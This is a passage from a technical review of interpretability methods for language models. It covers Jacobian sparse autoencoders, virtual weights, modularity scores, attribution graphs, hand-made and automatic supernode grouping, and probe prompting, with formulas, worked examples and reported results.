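Mismatches between the two dictionaries also create extra connections. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) explain in *SCALAR* that one dictionary may omit a feature that the other contains, or split it into several. The resulting connections come from how the SAEs were trained, not from the model.

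### Training for a sparse Jacobian

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained the two SAEs together and added a penalty on the Jacobian. They start from the function that turns input features into output features:

$$f_s = e_y \circ f \circ d_x \circ \tau_k .$$

The steps run from right to left. The TopK function τ_k keeps the k largest input activations, the first SAE's decoder d_x turns them into an activation vector, the MLP f transforms that vector, and the second SAE's encoder e_y turns the result into output features. The loss is

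$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat{x}) + \mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \lvert J_{ij} \rvert .$$

The first two terms are the mean squared reconstruction errors at the MLP's input x and output y. The third is an L1 penalty on the Jacobian's entries, and λ sets its strength. With λ = 0, the method trains two ordinary TopK SAEs.

Calculating the whole Jacobian would be impractical because, with about 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, it has about a trillion entries. But both SAEs use TopK, so only k input features and k output features are active on any token. The output encoder's TopK makes the derivatives of inactive outputs zero, and the function τ_k makes the derivatives with respect to inactive inputs zero. τ_k doesn't change the activations, since only k of them are nonzero already, but without it the derivatives with respect to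 inactive inputs could be nonzero. At most k × k entries per token can therefore be nonzero, which for k = 32 is 1,024 instead of about a billion.

The chain rule gives those entries directly:

$$J^{(\mathrm{active})} = \big(W_y^{\mathrm{enc}}\,W_2\big)\;\phi'(z)\;\big(W_1\,W_x^{\mathrm{dec}}\big).$$

The formula uses only the encoder rows and decoder columns of active features. W₁ and W₂ are the MLP's input and output weights, and φ′(z) is a diagonal matrix with the slope of each neuron's activation function on the current token. The right bracket contains the effect of each input feature on each neuron, and the left bracket contains the effect of each neuron on each output feature. Evaluating the formula takes three matrix multiplications, whereas automatic differentiation would need k backward passes.

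Training a pair of Jacobian SAEs on 100 million tokens took 72 minutes for Pythia-70m, the smallest of the open Pythia models used in these experiments. One ordinary SAE took 33 minutes, so two would take about 66, and the penalty adds only about 6 minutes.

The method has so far covered one MLP at a time, in models of up to 410 million parameters. Its derivation assumes the simple MLPs found in GPT-2, while most recent models have gated MLPs, in which pairs of signals multiply each other. Farnik and colleagues expect that extending the method to gated MLPs will be fairly easy.

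### How much sparser, and at what cost

No active entry is exactly zero, so Farnik and colleagues measured the share of possible entries above small thresholds such as 0.01. Jacobian SAEs had far fewer large entries than ordinary SAEs across 10 million tokens in layer 15 of Pythia-410m. They found the same pattern in Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m.

An L1 penalty could also produce this result by shrinking every entry equally, which would leave the pattern of connections unchanged. To check, Farnik and colleagues compared several norms of the Jacobian. Norms that depend on all the entries fell, while those that depend mainly on the few largest stayed roughly the same. The entries shrank a little, but the main effect was that fewer of them made up most of the total.

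With λ at about 0.5 for Pythia-410m and 1 for Pythia-70m, the SAEs preserved the model's predictions almost as well as ordinary SAEs, and their features scored about the same on automated interpretability tests. Larger values made reconstruction worse, almost entirely in the output SAE, so the sparsest graph may have the least accurate output features.

Farnik and colleagues repeated the analysis on transformers with randomly reset weights. Trained transformers had much sparser Jacobians than randomised ones with either kind of SAE, so the sparsity must come partly from what the model learned. The penalty also made a larger difference in the trained transformers. This control is useful because earlier work had found that ordinary SAE features score about equally well on automated interpretability tests whether the transformer is trained or randomised.

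A sparse table is useful only if removing its small entries has little effect on the model's output. Fillingham and colleagues tested this on a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. They ranked the connections between two SAEs by strength, kept only the strongest n, and computed each output feature from just the inputs still connected to it. They measured the KL divergence from the original model for many values of n. A smaller area under the curve of divergence against n means fewer connections are needed to approximate the original model.

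Jacobian SAEs reduced the total of this area over the four layers by 8.5% compared with ordinary TopK SAEs. The area fell by 24.5% and 9.6% in the two middle layers but rose by 14% in the last. In the first layer it rose about sevenfold from a very small base, and Fillingham and colleagues attribute this rise to a poorly tuned λ. The area also depends on reconstruction quality, so these figures do not isolate the effect of sparser connections. Still, they are much less impressive than the counts of large entries.

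Fillingham and colleagues could not train Jacobian SAEs effectively across whole transformer blocks. One obstacle is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector by its own mean and variance, so every output depends on every input. They had to fine-tune their model to replace it with a function that acts on each number separately.

Staircase SAEs, proposed for whole blocks, include all the features from earlier layers in each layer's dictionary. The area per possible connection was 63% smaller than with ordinary SAEs, but the total area was 29% larger because Staircase SAEs have more features and therefore more possible connections. Finding modules requires dividing the whole graph, so the larger total is a disadvantage.

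### When a derivative stands for an effect

A derivative measures the effect of a small change in a feature, whereas ablation sets the feature to zero. The two agree if the relation between the input and output features is linear. To test this, Farnik and colleagues varied one input feature, held the others fixed and traced the response of one output feature. Of 10,000 such curves, 88% were straight lines. Another 10% were flat up to a threshold, then jumped and continued in a straight line, and 2% had other shapes.

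They also lowered input features by 1, a large change given a median activation of 2.5. For 97.7% of 10 million pairs in Pythia-410m, the output feature changed by about the magnitude of the Jacobian entry. In most of the exceptions, the output feature was close to a threshold, and lowering the input switched it off.

This figure is for single pairs, but changing one input feature affects every active output feature at once. If each of 32 pairs had an independent 2.3% chance of failing, at least one would fail in about 53% of cases. The figure also leaves out features that were inactive before the change, because their entries are zero by construction.

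The Jacobian between layers does not capture changes in which features fire. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured these changes using ordinary TopK SAEs in the residual stream, one layer apart. Setting one feature to zero changed which features fired in the next SAE in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for most of the total change in activations.

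On one pair of SAEs from Pythia-70M, predictions from a Jacobian limited to the originally active features had a median error of 0.739, where 1 is the error of predicting no change. Li then used the derivatives to predict a new score for every feature, active or not, and selected the top 16 again, which reduced the median error to 0.121. The high initial error comes largely from TopK, since the limited Jacobian had an error of only 0.075 on a pair of ReLU SAEs.

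A graph of active features therefore misses many features that an ablation would switch on, though it is less clear that the model depends on them. When Li inserted the predicted activations into the model on a test of subject–verb agreement, the more accurate predictions gave a worse estimate of the change in output, with an error of 0.285 against 0.146 for the less accurate ones. Predicting no change would have given an error of 0.237. This is probably because the test left out the change in the SAE's reconstruction error, which offsets much of the switching after an ablation. Including the near-misses should help an analyst predict which features will fire, but there is no evidence yet that it produces better modules.

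### From one table per token to one graph

Each token has its own Jacobian and a different set of active features, so the analyst has to combine thousands or millions of Jacobians into one graph. The method of averaging can change which edges are strongest. The table below compares three invented pairs of features over 1,000 tokens.

| | Rare and strong | Frequent and weak | Frequent, with changing sign |
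|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on which both features fire | 10 | 500 | 500 |
| Jacobian entry on those tokens | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.1 on half, −0.1 on half |
| Plain mean, all tokens | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value, shared tokens only | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Mean absolute value, all tokens | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Root mean square, all tokens | 0.040 | 0.014 | 0.071 |

The plain mean is zero for the third pair because its positive and negative entries cancel. Averaging absolute values avoids this but discards the sign, so a module may contain both a feature and features it suppresses.

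The mean absolute value over shared tokens does not reflect how often the model uses a connection. Farnik and colleagues used this average to choose pairs to inspect. In one pair they found, both features fire just before the ending "'t" in words like "didn't" and "couldn't". The pair's Jacobian entries reach about 0.4, roughly 200 times the average over all pairs in that layer. But in 10,000 web documents, the median pair had a nonzero entry on only six tokens, so many of these averages rest on very little data.

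Averaging over all tokens accounts for frequency, but it can give a low score to a connection that is essential in a few contexts. The root mean square gives large entries more weight, so it ranks the rare, strong pair above the frequent, weak one, while the mean absolute value over all tokens ranks them in the opposite order. An analyst could also count the tokens on which an entry exceeds a threshold. This count measures how widely the model uses a connection, but it ignores the connection's strength above the threshold and favours features that fire often.

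The mean absolute value of a Jacobian entry over all tokens equals the share of tokens on which both features fire, multiplied by the mean absolute value on those tokens. The first factor is a co-activation score, so modules in a graph weighted by this mean may come mostly from co-activation, even though the edges are based on derivatives. One way to check is to set the second factor to the same value for every pair and divide the graph again. If the modules stay the same, the derivatives added little to the grouping.

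A derivative also does not account for how large the input feature's activation usually is. An entry of 0.1 from a feature with an activation of 20 has more effect than an entry of 0.4 from a feature with an activation of 1. Integrated gradients correct for this by averaging the derivative as the activations grow from zero to their actual values, then multiplying by the input feature's activation. Fillingham and colleagues ranked connections by the root mean square of the resulting attributions.

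### Virtual weights

The virtual weight between two transcoder features is an alternative that needs no averaging, because it is the fixed dot product of the earlier feature's decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) inserted SAEs and transcoders into a model to obtain a graph that is strictly linear through the MLPs and through the part of attention that carries information between tokens. Their method can therefore calculate each feature's effect without a linear approximation.

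A virtual weight connects features of two different MLPs, whereas an edge in a Jacobian SAE crosses a single MLP and shows which inputs produced an output. With transcoders, each MLP's computation happens inside the features themselves. A graph of virtual weights can therefore extend over many layers, but it describes the model only to the extent that each transcoder's Jacobian matches that of the MLP it replaces.

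Only direct connections are independent of the input. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, give a more general formula:

$$w_{s \to t} = d_s^{\top} \, J \, e_t .$$

Here d_s is the decoder direction of the earlier feature, e_t is the encoder direction of the later one, and J is the Jacobian of the residual stream between them. To calculate J, Yang and colleagues hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for one prompt, so the weight changes from prompt to prompt. Multiplying this weight by the earlier feature's activation gives an edge in an attribution graph. For the direct path, without normalisation, J is the identity matrix and the formula reduces to the dot product of d_s and e_t.

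The main problem with virtual weights is interference between unrelated features whose directions overlap. In 256 dimensions, for example, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 0.06 in absolute value. Among 4,096 random unit vectors, about five would have a dot product above 0.2 in absolute value with a given feature's direction. A large virtual weight can therefore connect two features that never fire on the same text. Such a weight has no effect on the model's behaviour, but a clustering algorithm would treat it as a strong edge.

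*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines this problem in a one-layer transformer with a transcoder of 4,096 features. The model has 2.9 million parameters, but about 331 million virtual weights connect its tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

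Removing small weights would not solve the problem, because helpful and harmful weights occur at every size. A weight's effectiveness is a better guide to whether to remove it. The study defines effectiveness as the estimated KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the weight, averaged over about 537 million tokens. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1 nats. The most effective weights were mostly helpful, but some were harmful.

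Even after removing 70% of the weights, about 100 million remain, so the graph is far from sparse. The model also has only one layer, so it has none of the connections between transcoder features in different layers that are needed to find modules spanning several layers. But there is evidence of the same problem in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, where many virtual weights connect features that never fired together in millions of tokens.

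A correction that takes less compute is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how much the two features fire together. The study found that such measures are quite similar to effectiveness. But the graph then depends on a sample of text and partly on co-activation, much like a Jacobian averaged over all tokens.

### Sparse does not mean modular

Sparsity is a matter of how many strong edges a graph has, while modularity depends on where they are. Take four input features, four output features and eight edges of equal strength. The columns below are inputs, the rows are outputs, and a 1 marks an edge:

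$$
\text{blocks: }
\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&1\\ 0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}
\qquad
\text{ring: }
\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0&0\\ 0&1&1&0\\ 0&0&1&1\\ 1&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}
$$

In both tables every feature has exactly two edges. In the first, two inputs connect only to two outputs, and the other two inputs only to the other two outputs. Each block contains four of the eight edges, and its nodes have a total degree of 8 out of 16, so

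$$Q = 2 \times \left( \frac{4}{8} - \left(\frac{8}{16}\right)^2 \right) = 0.5 .$$

In the second table, the edges form a single ring through all eight features, so any division has to cut some of them. Cutting the ring into two equal arcs leaves six edges inside groups and gives Q = 0.25. The best division has three arcs, of three, three and two features. It keeps five edges inside groups:

$$Q = \frac{5}{8} - \left(\frac{6}{16}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{6}{16}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{4}{16}\right)^2 \approx 0.28 .$$

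The standard score's random baseline includes edges between two inputs or two outputs, which are impossible in this graph. Restricting the baseline to input-to-output edges raises the ring's best score to about 0.31 and leaves the blocks' score at 0.5.

If the ones are Jacobian entries, the L1 penalty is the same for both tables. Training a Jacobian SAE therefore does not favour blocks over a ring, and a low count of large entries is not evidence of modules.

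No study appears to have divided a sparse feature Jacobian into groups. Farnik and colleagues examined connections one pair at a time, and Fillingham and colleagues ranked and removed them. It is therefore unknown whether the Jacobians of trained language models look more like the blocks or the ring.

### The Local Interaction Basis

The closest precedent is the Local Interaction Basis, which Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in 2024. They rotated the activations instead of learning a sparse dictionary. They first dropped directions in which a layer's activations hardly vary and scaled the rest to equal variance. Then, working backwards from the output, they used the Jacobians from each layer to the next, computed over many inputs, to find the directions that most affect the next layer, and rotated the activations to align with them. Finally, they built a graph whose edge weights were root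 mean squares of integrated gradients and divided it into modules with the Leiden algorithm.

In small image classifiers, the method preserved accuracy with fewer edges than principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. The method also isolated one direction in each layer that separates animals from vehicles. Another test used transformers that add numbers modulo 113 by combining waves of a few frequencies, so a good division should give each frequency its own module. The modules mostly matched single frequencies in one of five models, but that model was chosen as the clearest case and divided with an adjusted Leiden setting. Results were less clear in the other models, and Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the division was unreliable.

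In GPT-2 small, they could remove 80% to 95% of the edges with either method while raising the loss by less than 0.1, but they found no evidence of modules. They suspect that the method failed on language models because it allows no more features than dimensions. Jacobian SAEs do not have that limit, but no one has tested whether they would reveal modules.

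## Grouping the nodes of an attribution graph

An attribution graph leaves out every feature that is inactive on the prompt under study, which avoids most interference and makes the graph much smaller than a table of virtual weights. However, a group found in the graph may not exist on any other prompt.

### Building the graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start by replacing every MLP in the model with transcoder features to build what they call a replacement model. On its own, it only roughly reproduces the original. With their largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model, its most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts.

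They therefore correct the copy separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalisation factors, and hold both fixed. At every layer and token, they also add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The corrected copy gives exactly the original output on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the copy and the original compute the output in the same way. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but became less similar over further layers.

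The graph has four kinds of node: prompt tokens, active features, likely next tokens, and error nodes. A feature has a separate node for each token on which it fires. An error node stands for the correction at one layer and token. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the graph does not show what produced the missing activity.

An edge's value is the source's activation times a virtual weight. Here, the virtual weight covers all the linear paths from the source to the target, along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. For a cross-layer transcoder feature, it adds up everything the feature writes before the target's layer. Error nodes and prompt tokens have no activation, so the value of their edges is just the virtual weight.

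With attention and normalisation fixed, the weights of the edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation threshold. If a Texas feature receives 3 from a Dallas feature, 1.5 from a "state" feature and −0.5 from an error node, its input is 4.

With attention frozen, the graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why attention moved it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku traced the answer "B" back to the "B" in the list of options, but it didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year.

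### Pruning by influence

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on each other node through paths of any length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

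The first term covers direct edges, the second covers two-step paths, and so on. Suppose a Texas feature supplies 0.5 of the input to the "Austin" output, and a Dallas feature directly supplies another 0.2. If the Dallas feature also supplies 0.8 of the Texas feature's input, its total influence on "Austin" is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.6.

By default, they keep the most influential nodes that together carry about 80% of the influence, then the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500. They acknowledge that the cut-off is arbitrary, and it affects how many nodes are left to group. On one prompt about an acronym, a 95% threshold left 236 nodes, 80% left 55 and 70% left 27.

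Influence predicts the effect of an ablation reasonably well. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured change in the second feature when the first was ablated.

### From Dallas to Austin

The standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", where the answer depends on a state that isn't named. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) traced this prompt in Gemma 2 2B with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building these graphs, and a cross-layer transcoder of 2.5 million features. They found features for Texas between the token "Dallas" and the output "Austin", which suggests that the model first recalls the state and then its capital. The annotated graph has groups for Texas, "capital", "state", and features that promote the names of capital cities.

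To test the Texas group, Hanna and colleagues built a second graph for a prompt about Oakland and found a matching group for California. They then multiplied the Texas activations by −4 on the Dallas prompt and set the California features to ten times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

Such large multiples are common in these experiments. Ameisen and colleagues suspect they are needed because the features capture only part of the mechanism. The swap is good evidence that the two groups carry the identity of the state, but it doesn't show that either group is complete.

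### Supernodes made by hand

Ameisen and colleagues call a group of nodes like the Texas features a supernode. They group nodes because many features in a graph differ in ways that don't matter for the prompt. When their 18-layer model completes the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes.

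The researchers' criteria for grouping depend on the claim they want to make. They sometimes group features that fire in similar contexts, and sometimes features that have similar effects on the output or similar edges. They generally want the members of a group to promote one another and to affect later nodes with the same sign. They also accept a feature with several meanings if one of those meanings fits the group. For example, the Michael Jordan supernode includes a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy".

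These judgements take time. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) say in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that a researcher needs one to two hours to annotate one graph. Software has made the task more convenient, but users of *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders, still define the groups themselves. They can then intervene on a whole group at once. Hand-made groups are also hard to check, and Ameisen and colleagues did not try to measure how coherent theirs were.

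### What merging does to the edges

Once several nodes become one, their edges have to be combined. For a source group S and a target group T, Ameisen and colleagues use

$$A_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} x_t \sum_{s \in S} A_{s \to t}}{\sum_{t \in T} x_t},$$

where the A on the right is the edge from node s to node t, and x_t is the share of node t's input that comes from outside its own group. The formula sums the edges from the source group to each target node, then averages over the target nodes. Nodes driven mainly by other members of their own group count for less.

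Suppose the Dallas group sends a total of 0.6 to one Texas feature and 0.2 to another. The first Texas feature gets all its input from outside the Texas group, and the second gets half of its input from the first, so their weights are 1 and 0.5. The merged edge is (1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) / 1.5, or about 0.47, compared with 0.4 for a plain average.

When nodes are merged by summing their edges, edges of opposite sign cancel. If one member of a group adds 0.5 to the output "Austin" and another subtracts 0.4, the merged edge is 0.1, and the group looks almost irrelevant. Pruning uses absolute values, so it would keep both members. Summing absolute values when merging would give 0.9 but hide that the two members have opposite effects. Splitting the group is better, which is why it matters that a group's members affect later nodes with the same sign.

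Merging can also hide the order in which features activate. Edges between individual features run only forward through the layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer. If all the features for each place are merged into one supernode, the graph has edges in both directions and no longer shows that the Copenhagen features came first.

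### Probe prompting

A feature's activity on one prompt is often ambiguous. A feature that peaks on the word "is" at the end of the Dallas prompt might detect "is" or promote the next word. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, resolve this by measuring the same features on a few related prompts. They used Gemma 2 2B and a cross-layer transcoder. Their procedure has five steps.

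1. Build the attribution graph and keep the most influential features, up to 95% of the total influence.
2. Have a language model list the main concepts in the prompt and write four or five probe prompts about them. The probes for Dallas include "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas" and "The capital city of Texas is Austin".
3. Record each feature's activation on every token of every probe.
4. Assign each feature a role using fixed rules, and name it after a content word.
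5. Merge features that have the same role and the same name, leaving out any whose role or name is consistent in fewer than 60% of the probes.

The rules depend on whether a feature peaks on content words or on function words, a fixed list of 87 words such as "is", "the" and "of". Each feature gets its role from the first rule that fits.

| Order | Condition | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The feature has a single peak token, the same in at least 80% of probes | Detects one token, such as "iPhone" |
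| 2 | Its highest activation on function words exceeds its highest on content words by at least 50% of its overall maximum, with a confidence of at least 0.9, in layer 7 or later | Promotes a word, as in "Say (capital)" |
| 3 | Its activation is spread over the prompt (median sparsity below 0.45) | Represents a relationship |
| 4 | It is in layer 3 or earlier, or peaks on content words with a confidence of at least 0.5, or falls short of the 50% margin in rule 2 | Represents a concept, such as Edward Hopper |
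| 5 | No other rule fits | Excluded |

One feature activated at only 3.6 on "is" in the Dallas prompt. Across the probes it peaked on "is", "the" and "as", reaching about 63 on a "the" just before "capital city". Because these are function words, the procedure searched within seven tokens for the nearest content word and named the feature "Say (capital)".

The fourth rule accepts nearly everything that the first three reject, so the concept role is partly a default. Birardi and Paulo tuned the thresholds by hand on pilot graphs, but the exact values matter little, because moving any of the four main thresholds by 10% changed at most 1.5% of the assignments. The number of roles is less certain, since clustering algorithms applied to the same measurements favored between 8 and 13 groups.

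On the Dallas prompt, the procedure placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight groups: Dallas, Texas, Austin, capital, state, Say (Texas), Say (Austin) and Say (capital). About 53% of the influence from the prompt to the output passed through these groups. In the human-annotated graph, which has only 21 grouped features, the figure was 30%.

Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by swapping answers. For instance, to change the model's answer from Indiana's capital to Minnesota's, they suppressed the groups from the Indiana graph, amplified those from the Minnesota graph and checked whether the continuation contained the new answer. They allowed attention to change. One control used random features, matched in number and layer. Another used the most influential features, up to the same total influence.

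| Task | Pairs | Probe-prompting groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% (56 pairs) |

The scores for the groups are the best of up to seven attempts. Each task has three kinds of group (for example, the city, the state and the capital), and Birardi and Paulo tried every combination of them for each pair and also tuned the strength. With all three kinds at the default strength, the success rate was 31.4% for capitals and 6.7% for books. Including groups for the entity named in the prompt usually lowered the success rate.

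The advantage over the controls does not come only from having several attempts. In a separate test with Dallas as the target and the other 49 states as sources, Birardi and Paulo shuffled the labels of the human-annotated features and kept all seven combinations. None of the 49 swaps worked. The correctly labeled human groups succeeded for 38 states and the automatic groups for 40, but the human groups amplified an average of only 4 features per attempt, compared with 96.5 for the automatic groups.

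The controls also show that removing the original answer proves very little. At default settings, random features removed it in 83% of the swaps between states, and the labelled groups removed it in 93%. In the other three tasks, random features removed it more often than the labelled groups did. Researchers who test a module by ablation therefore need to predict both what the model will stop doing and what it will do instead.

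Some failures come from mislabeled groups. When Birardi and Paulo amplified the "company" group for Oculus, the model's top answer became "Rift", the company's product, instead of the founder's name. When they amplified the Kansas groups in place of Vermont's, the model produced Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka.

### Grouping by description

Patel and colleagues tried a simpler approach, in which GPT-5 mini groups features based on short descriptions of them. They used Gemma 2 2B with transcoders that each cover a single layer. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature using five passages that activate it and the tokens that it most promotes and suppresses. It then groups the features in three passes.

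1. GPT-5 mini receives the 50 most influential features, proposes named groups and assigns features to them. It can leave a feature ungrouped.
2. It receives the remaining features in batches of 50 and places each in an existing group, in a new one (which should be rare) or in none.
3. It reviews the result, merging equivalent groups, dropping irrelevant ones and moving misplaced features.

The instructions separate features that represent a concept from features that promote the word for it, so "Texas" and "say Texas" can't share a group. Features that suppress a concept also stay separate, which should prevent some of the cancellation described above. Features for grammar and punctuation usually remain ungrouped. Processing costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for a graph of about 585 features.

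Patel and colleagues compared the results with groups made by people on 15 annotated graphs. In their feature detection test, a language model is given a description of a group and ten feature descriptions, and must pick the one feature that belongs. It was right 80.8% of the time for groups made from the top 50 features, 66.6% for the human groups, which were similar in size, and 22.1% for random groups. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

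This test favours the automatic method because it measures whether the descriptions match, and the method groups features by their descriptions. Human annotators may also have used edges and token positions, which the test doesn't measure. In a second test, the model had to pick which five of ten passages activate a group's features. It scored 81.7% on the automatic groups and 81.8% on the human ones. Overall, the automatic groups seem about as coherent as the human ones.

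They then tried 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. The method produced a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the right features were in the graph but the method had not grouped them, and in the third, the pruned graph contained no such feature. GPT-5 mini receives the prompt and the model's three most likely answers during grouping, so it could infer from them that a Texas group should exist, although its instructions require names to come from the feature descriptions.

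Steering gives some evidence that the groups affect the model's answers. Setting an intermediate group's activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it, whether or not the model had originally been right. Patel and colleagues don't report a control that steers other features of equal influence. Birardi and Paulo's results suggest that such a control matters less for the increase than for the decrease, because random features readily suppress an answer but rarely promote a chosen one.

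### Coherent groups that miss the mechanism

Addition was a harder test because earlier work had already described a mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 along parallel paths. Some features track the approximate size of the sum, while others determine its last digit, including one that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The answer stayed roughly the same size, but its last digit was now that of 9 + 9.

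Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition prompts and had a language model classify the names of the 1,885 resulting groups. About 65% of the names referred to something visible in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign, and 29% referred to outputting a number. Only 12 names, less than 1%, referred to an arithmetic mechanism.

The groups nevertheless scored well for coherence. On 20 of these graphs, feature detection was 87%, higher than the 66.6% for human groups on the earlier prompts. But coherent labels do not show that the decomposition is correct. A group called "digit tokens" can pass such a test easily because all its members respond to digits, even if it merges two parts of the mechanism, with some members belonging to the path for the last digit and others to the path for the approximate size.

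The problem may start with the feature descriptions, before any grouping. Ameisen and colleagues made similar mistakes when they labelled addition features from passages of text. They thought the feature for 6 + 9 represented sums ending in 5, because a 5 often followed it. They identified it correctly only after plotting its activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. No method of grouping descriptions can recover a distinction that the descriptions leave out. The experiment also does not rule out that Gemma 2 2B adds differently from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or that its transcoders lack the relevant features.

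### Grouping by meaning and grouping by edges

Both automatic methods group features by what they appear to represent. Patel and colleagues ignore each feature's layer and position and the edges between features. Birardi and Paulo select features by influence and use layers in their rules, but they don't use edges to form groups. Two Texas features will therefore usually end up together even if one drives the output "Austin" and the other has no effect on it.

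Dividing the graph by its edges would answer a different question. Suppose there are two features each for Dallas, Texas and Austin. Each Dallas feature has an edge of weight 1 to both Texas features, and each Texas feature has one to both Austin features. There are eight edges, all of them between groups, and the three groups have total degrees of 4, 8 and 4. If the edges' direction is ignored, the modularity score of the division into Dallas, Texas and Austin is

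$$Q = 0 - \left(\frac{4}{16}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{8}{16}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{4}{16}\right)^2 = -0.375 .$$

Putting all six features in one group scores 0, so an algorithm that maximises Q would prefer it. Modularity is higher when groups have strong internal edges, and in an attribution graph the strong edges often run from one step of the computation to the next. A module found this way is likely to be a pathway, such as all the features from Dallas to Austin, whereas a supernode is usually one step in a pathway. Real supernodes do have some internal edges, because features for the same thing in successive layers often amplify one another, but these may not outweigh the edges to other groups.

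Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering on the matrix of edges and, separately, on the features' decoder directions. They report that neither method produced the full range of groups they needed, but they give no scores, so it is unclear how far either fell short. *ADAG* (2026) clusters features with similar attribution profiles, meaning that the input influences them in similar ways and they have similar effects on the output.

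An analyst can still use edges to check groups based on meaning. If the members of a Texas group receive input from different parts of the graph or have opposite effects on "Austin", the group should probably be split. If two groups with different names have nearly the same incoming and outgoing edges, they may serve the same function on that prompt.

### From one prompt to another

A group from a single graph may not reappear on the next prompt, even when the model is doing the same thing. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Each feature that promotes "during" fired on only some of the prompts, and the features seemed to become more specific as the dictionary grew. A "say during" group made from one of these graphs would leave out features that promote "during" in the others.

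Birardi and Paulo measured how much the graphs for different entities overlap. The Jaccard similarity between their feature sets averaged 0.47 for pairs of US states and 0.29 for pairs of paintings. For states, it fell from 0.54 in early layers to 0.29 in late ones, so groups close to the output are the least likely to carry over from one entity's graph to another's.

A feature can also reappear in a different group. Among features shared by the graphs for two states, 77% stayed in the same group, 16% moved to a corresponding one, and 7% moved to an unrelated one. For books, 40% were in unrelated groups, although Birardi and Paulo think this is partly because their method of matching names works poorly on literary titles.

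Fifteen features that belonged to "Say (Austin)" in the Dallas graph belonged to "Say (Sacramento)" in the Oakland graph. These features probably promote capital cities in general, and were labeled "Say (Austin)" because Austin was the capital in the Dallas probes. An analyst who saw only the Dallas graph would have overestimated how many features the model has for Austin. Running the same procedure on a second city exposes the error, but Hanna and colleagues point out that there is no established way to combine many such graphs into one account of how the model performs a task.

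## Grouping features by their effects on the output

The features that make "during" a more likely next token in Claude 3.5 Haiku fire on different prompts, so a co-activation graph could miss that they are related. To group features by their effects, an analyst describes each one by a vector of its effects on possible next tokens and compares the vectors, usually by cosine similarity. This is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

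### Direct, estimated and measured effects

A transformer scores every possible next token by multiplying the final residual stream by a table of weights, the unembedding matrix. These scores, or logits, determine the probabilities. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the same matrix gives the feature's direct effect on every token, which *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) writes as

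$$r_f = d_f W_U .$$

Here d_f is the decoder direction and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The calculation uses no text, so it works even for two features that never fire in the same document.

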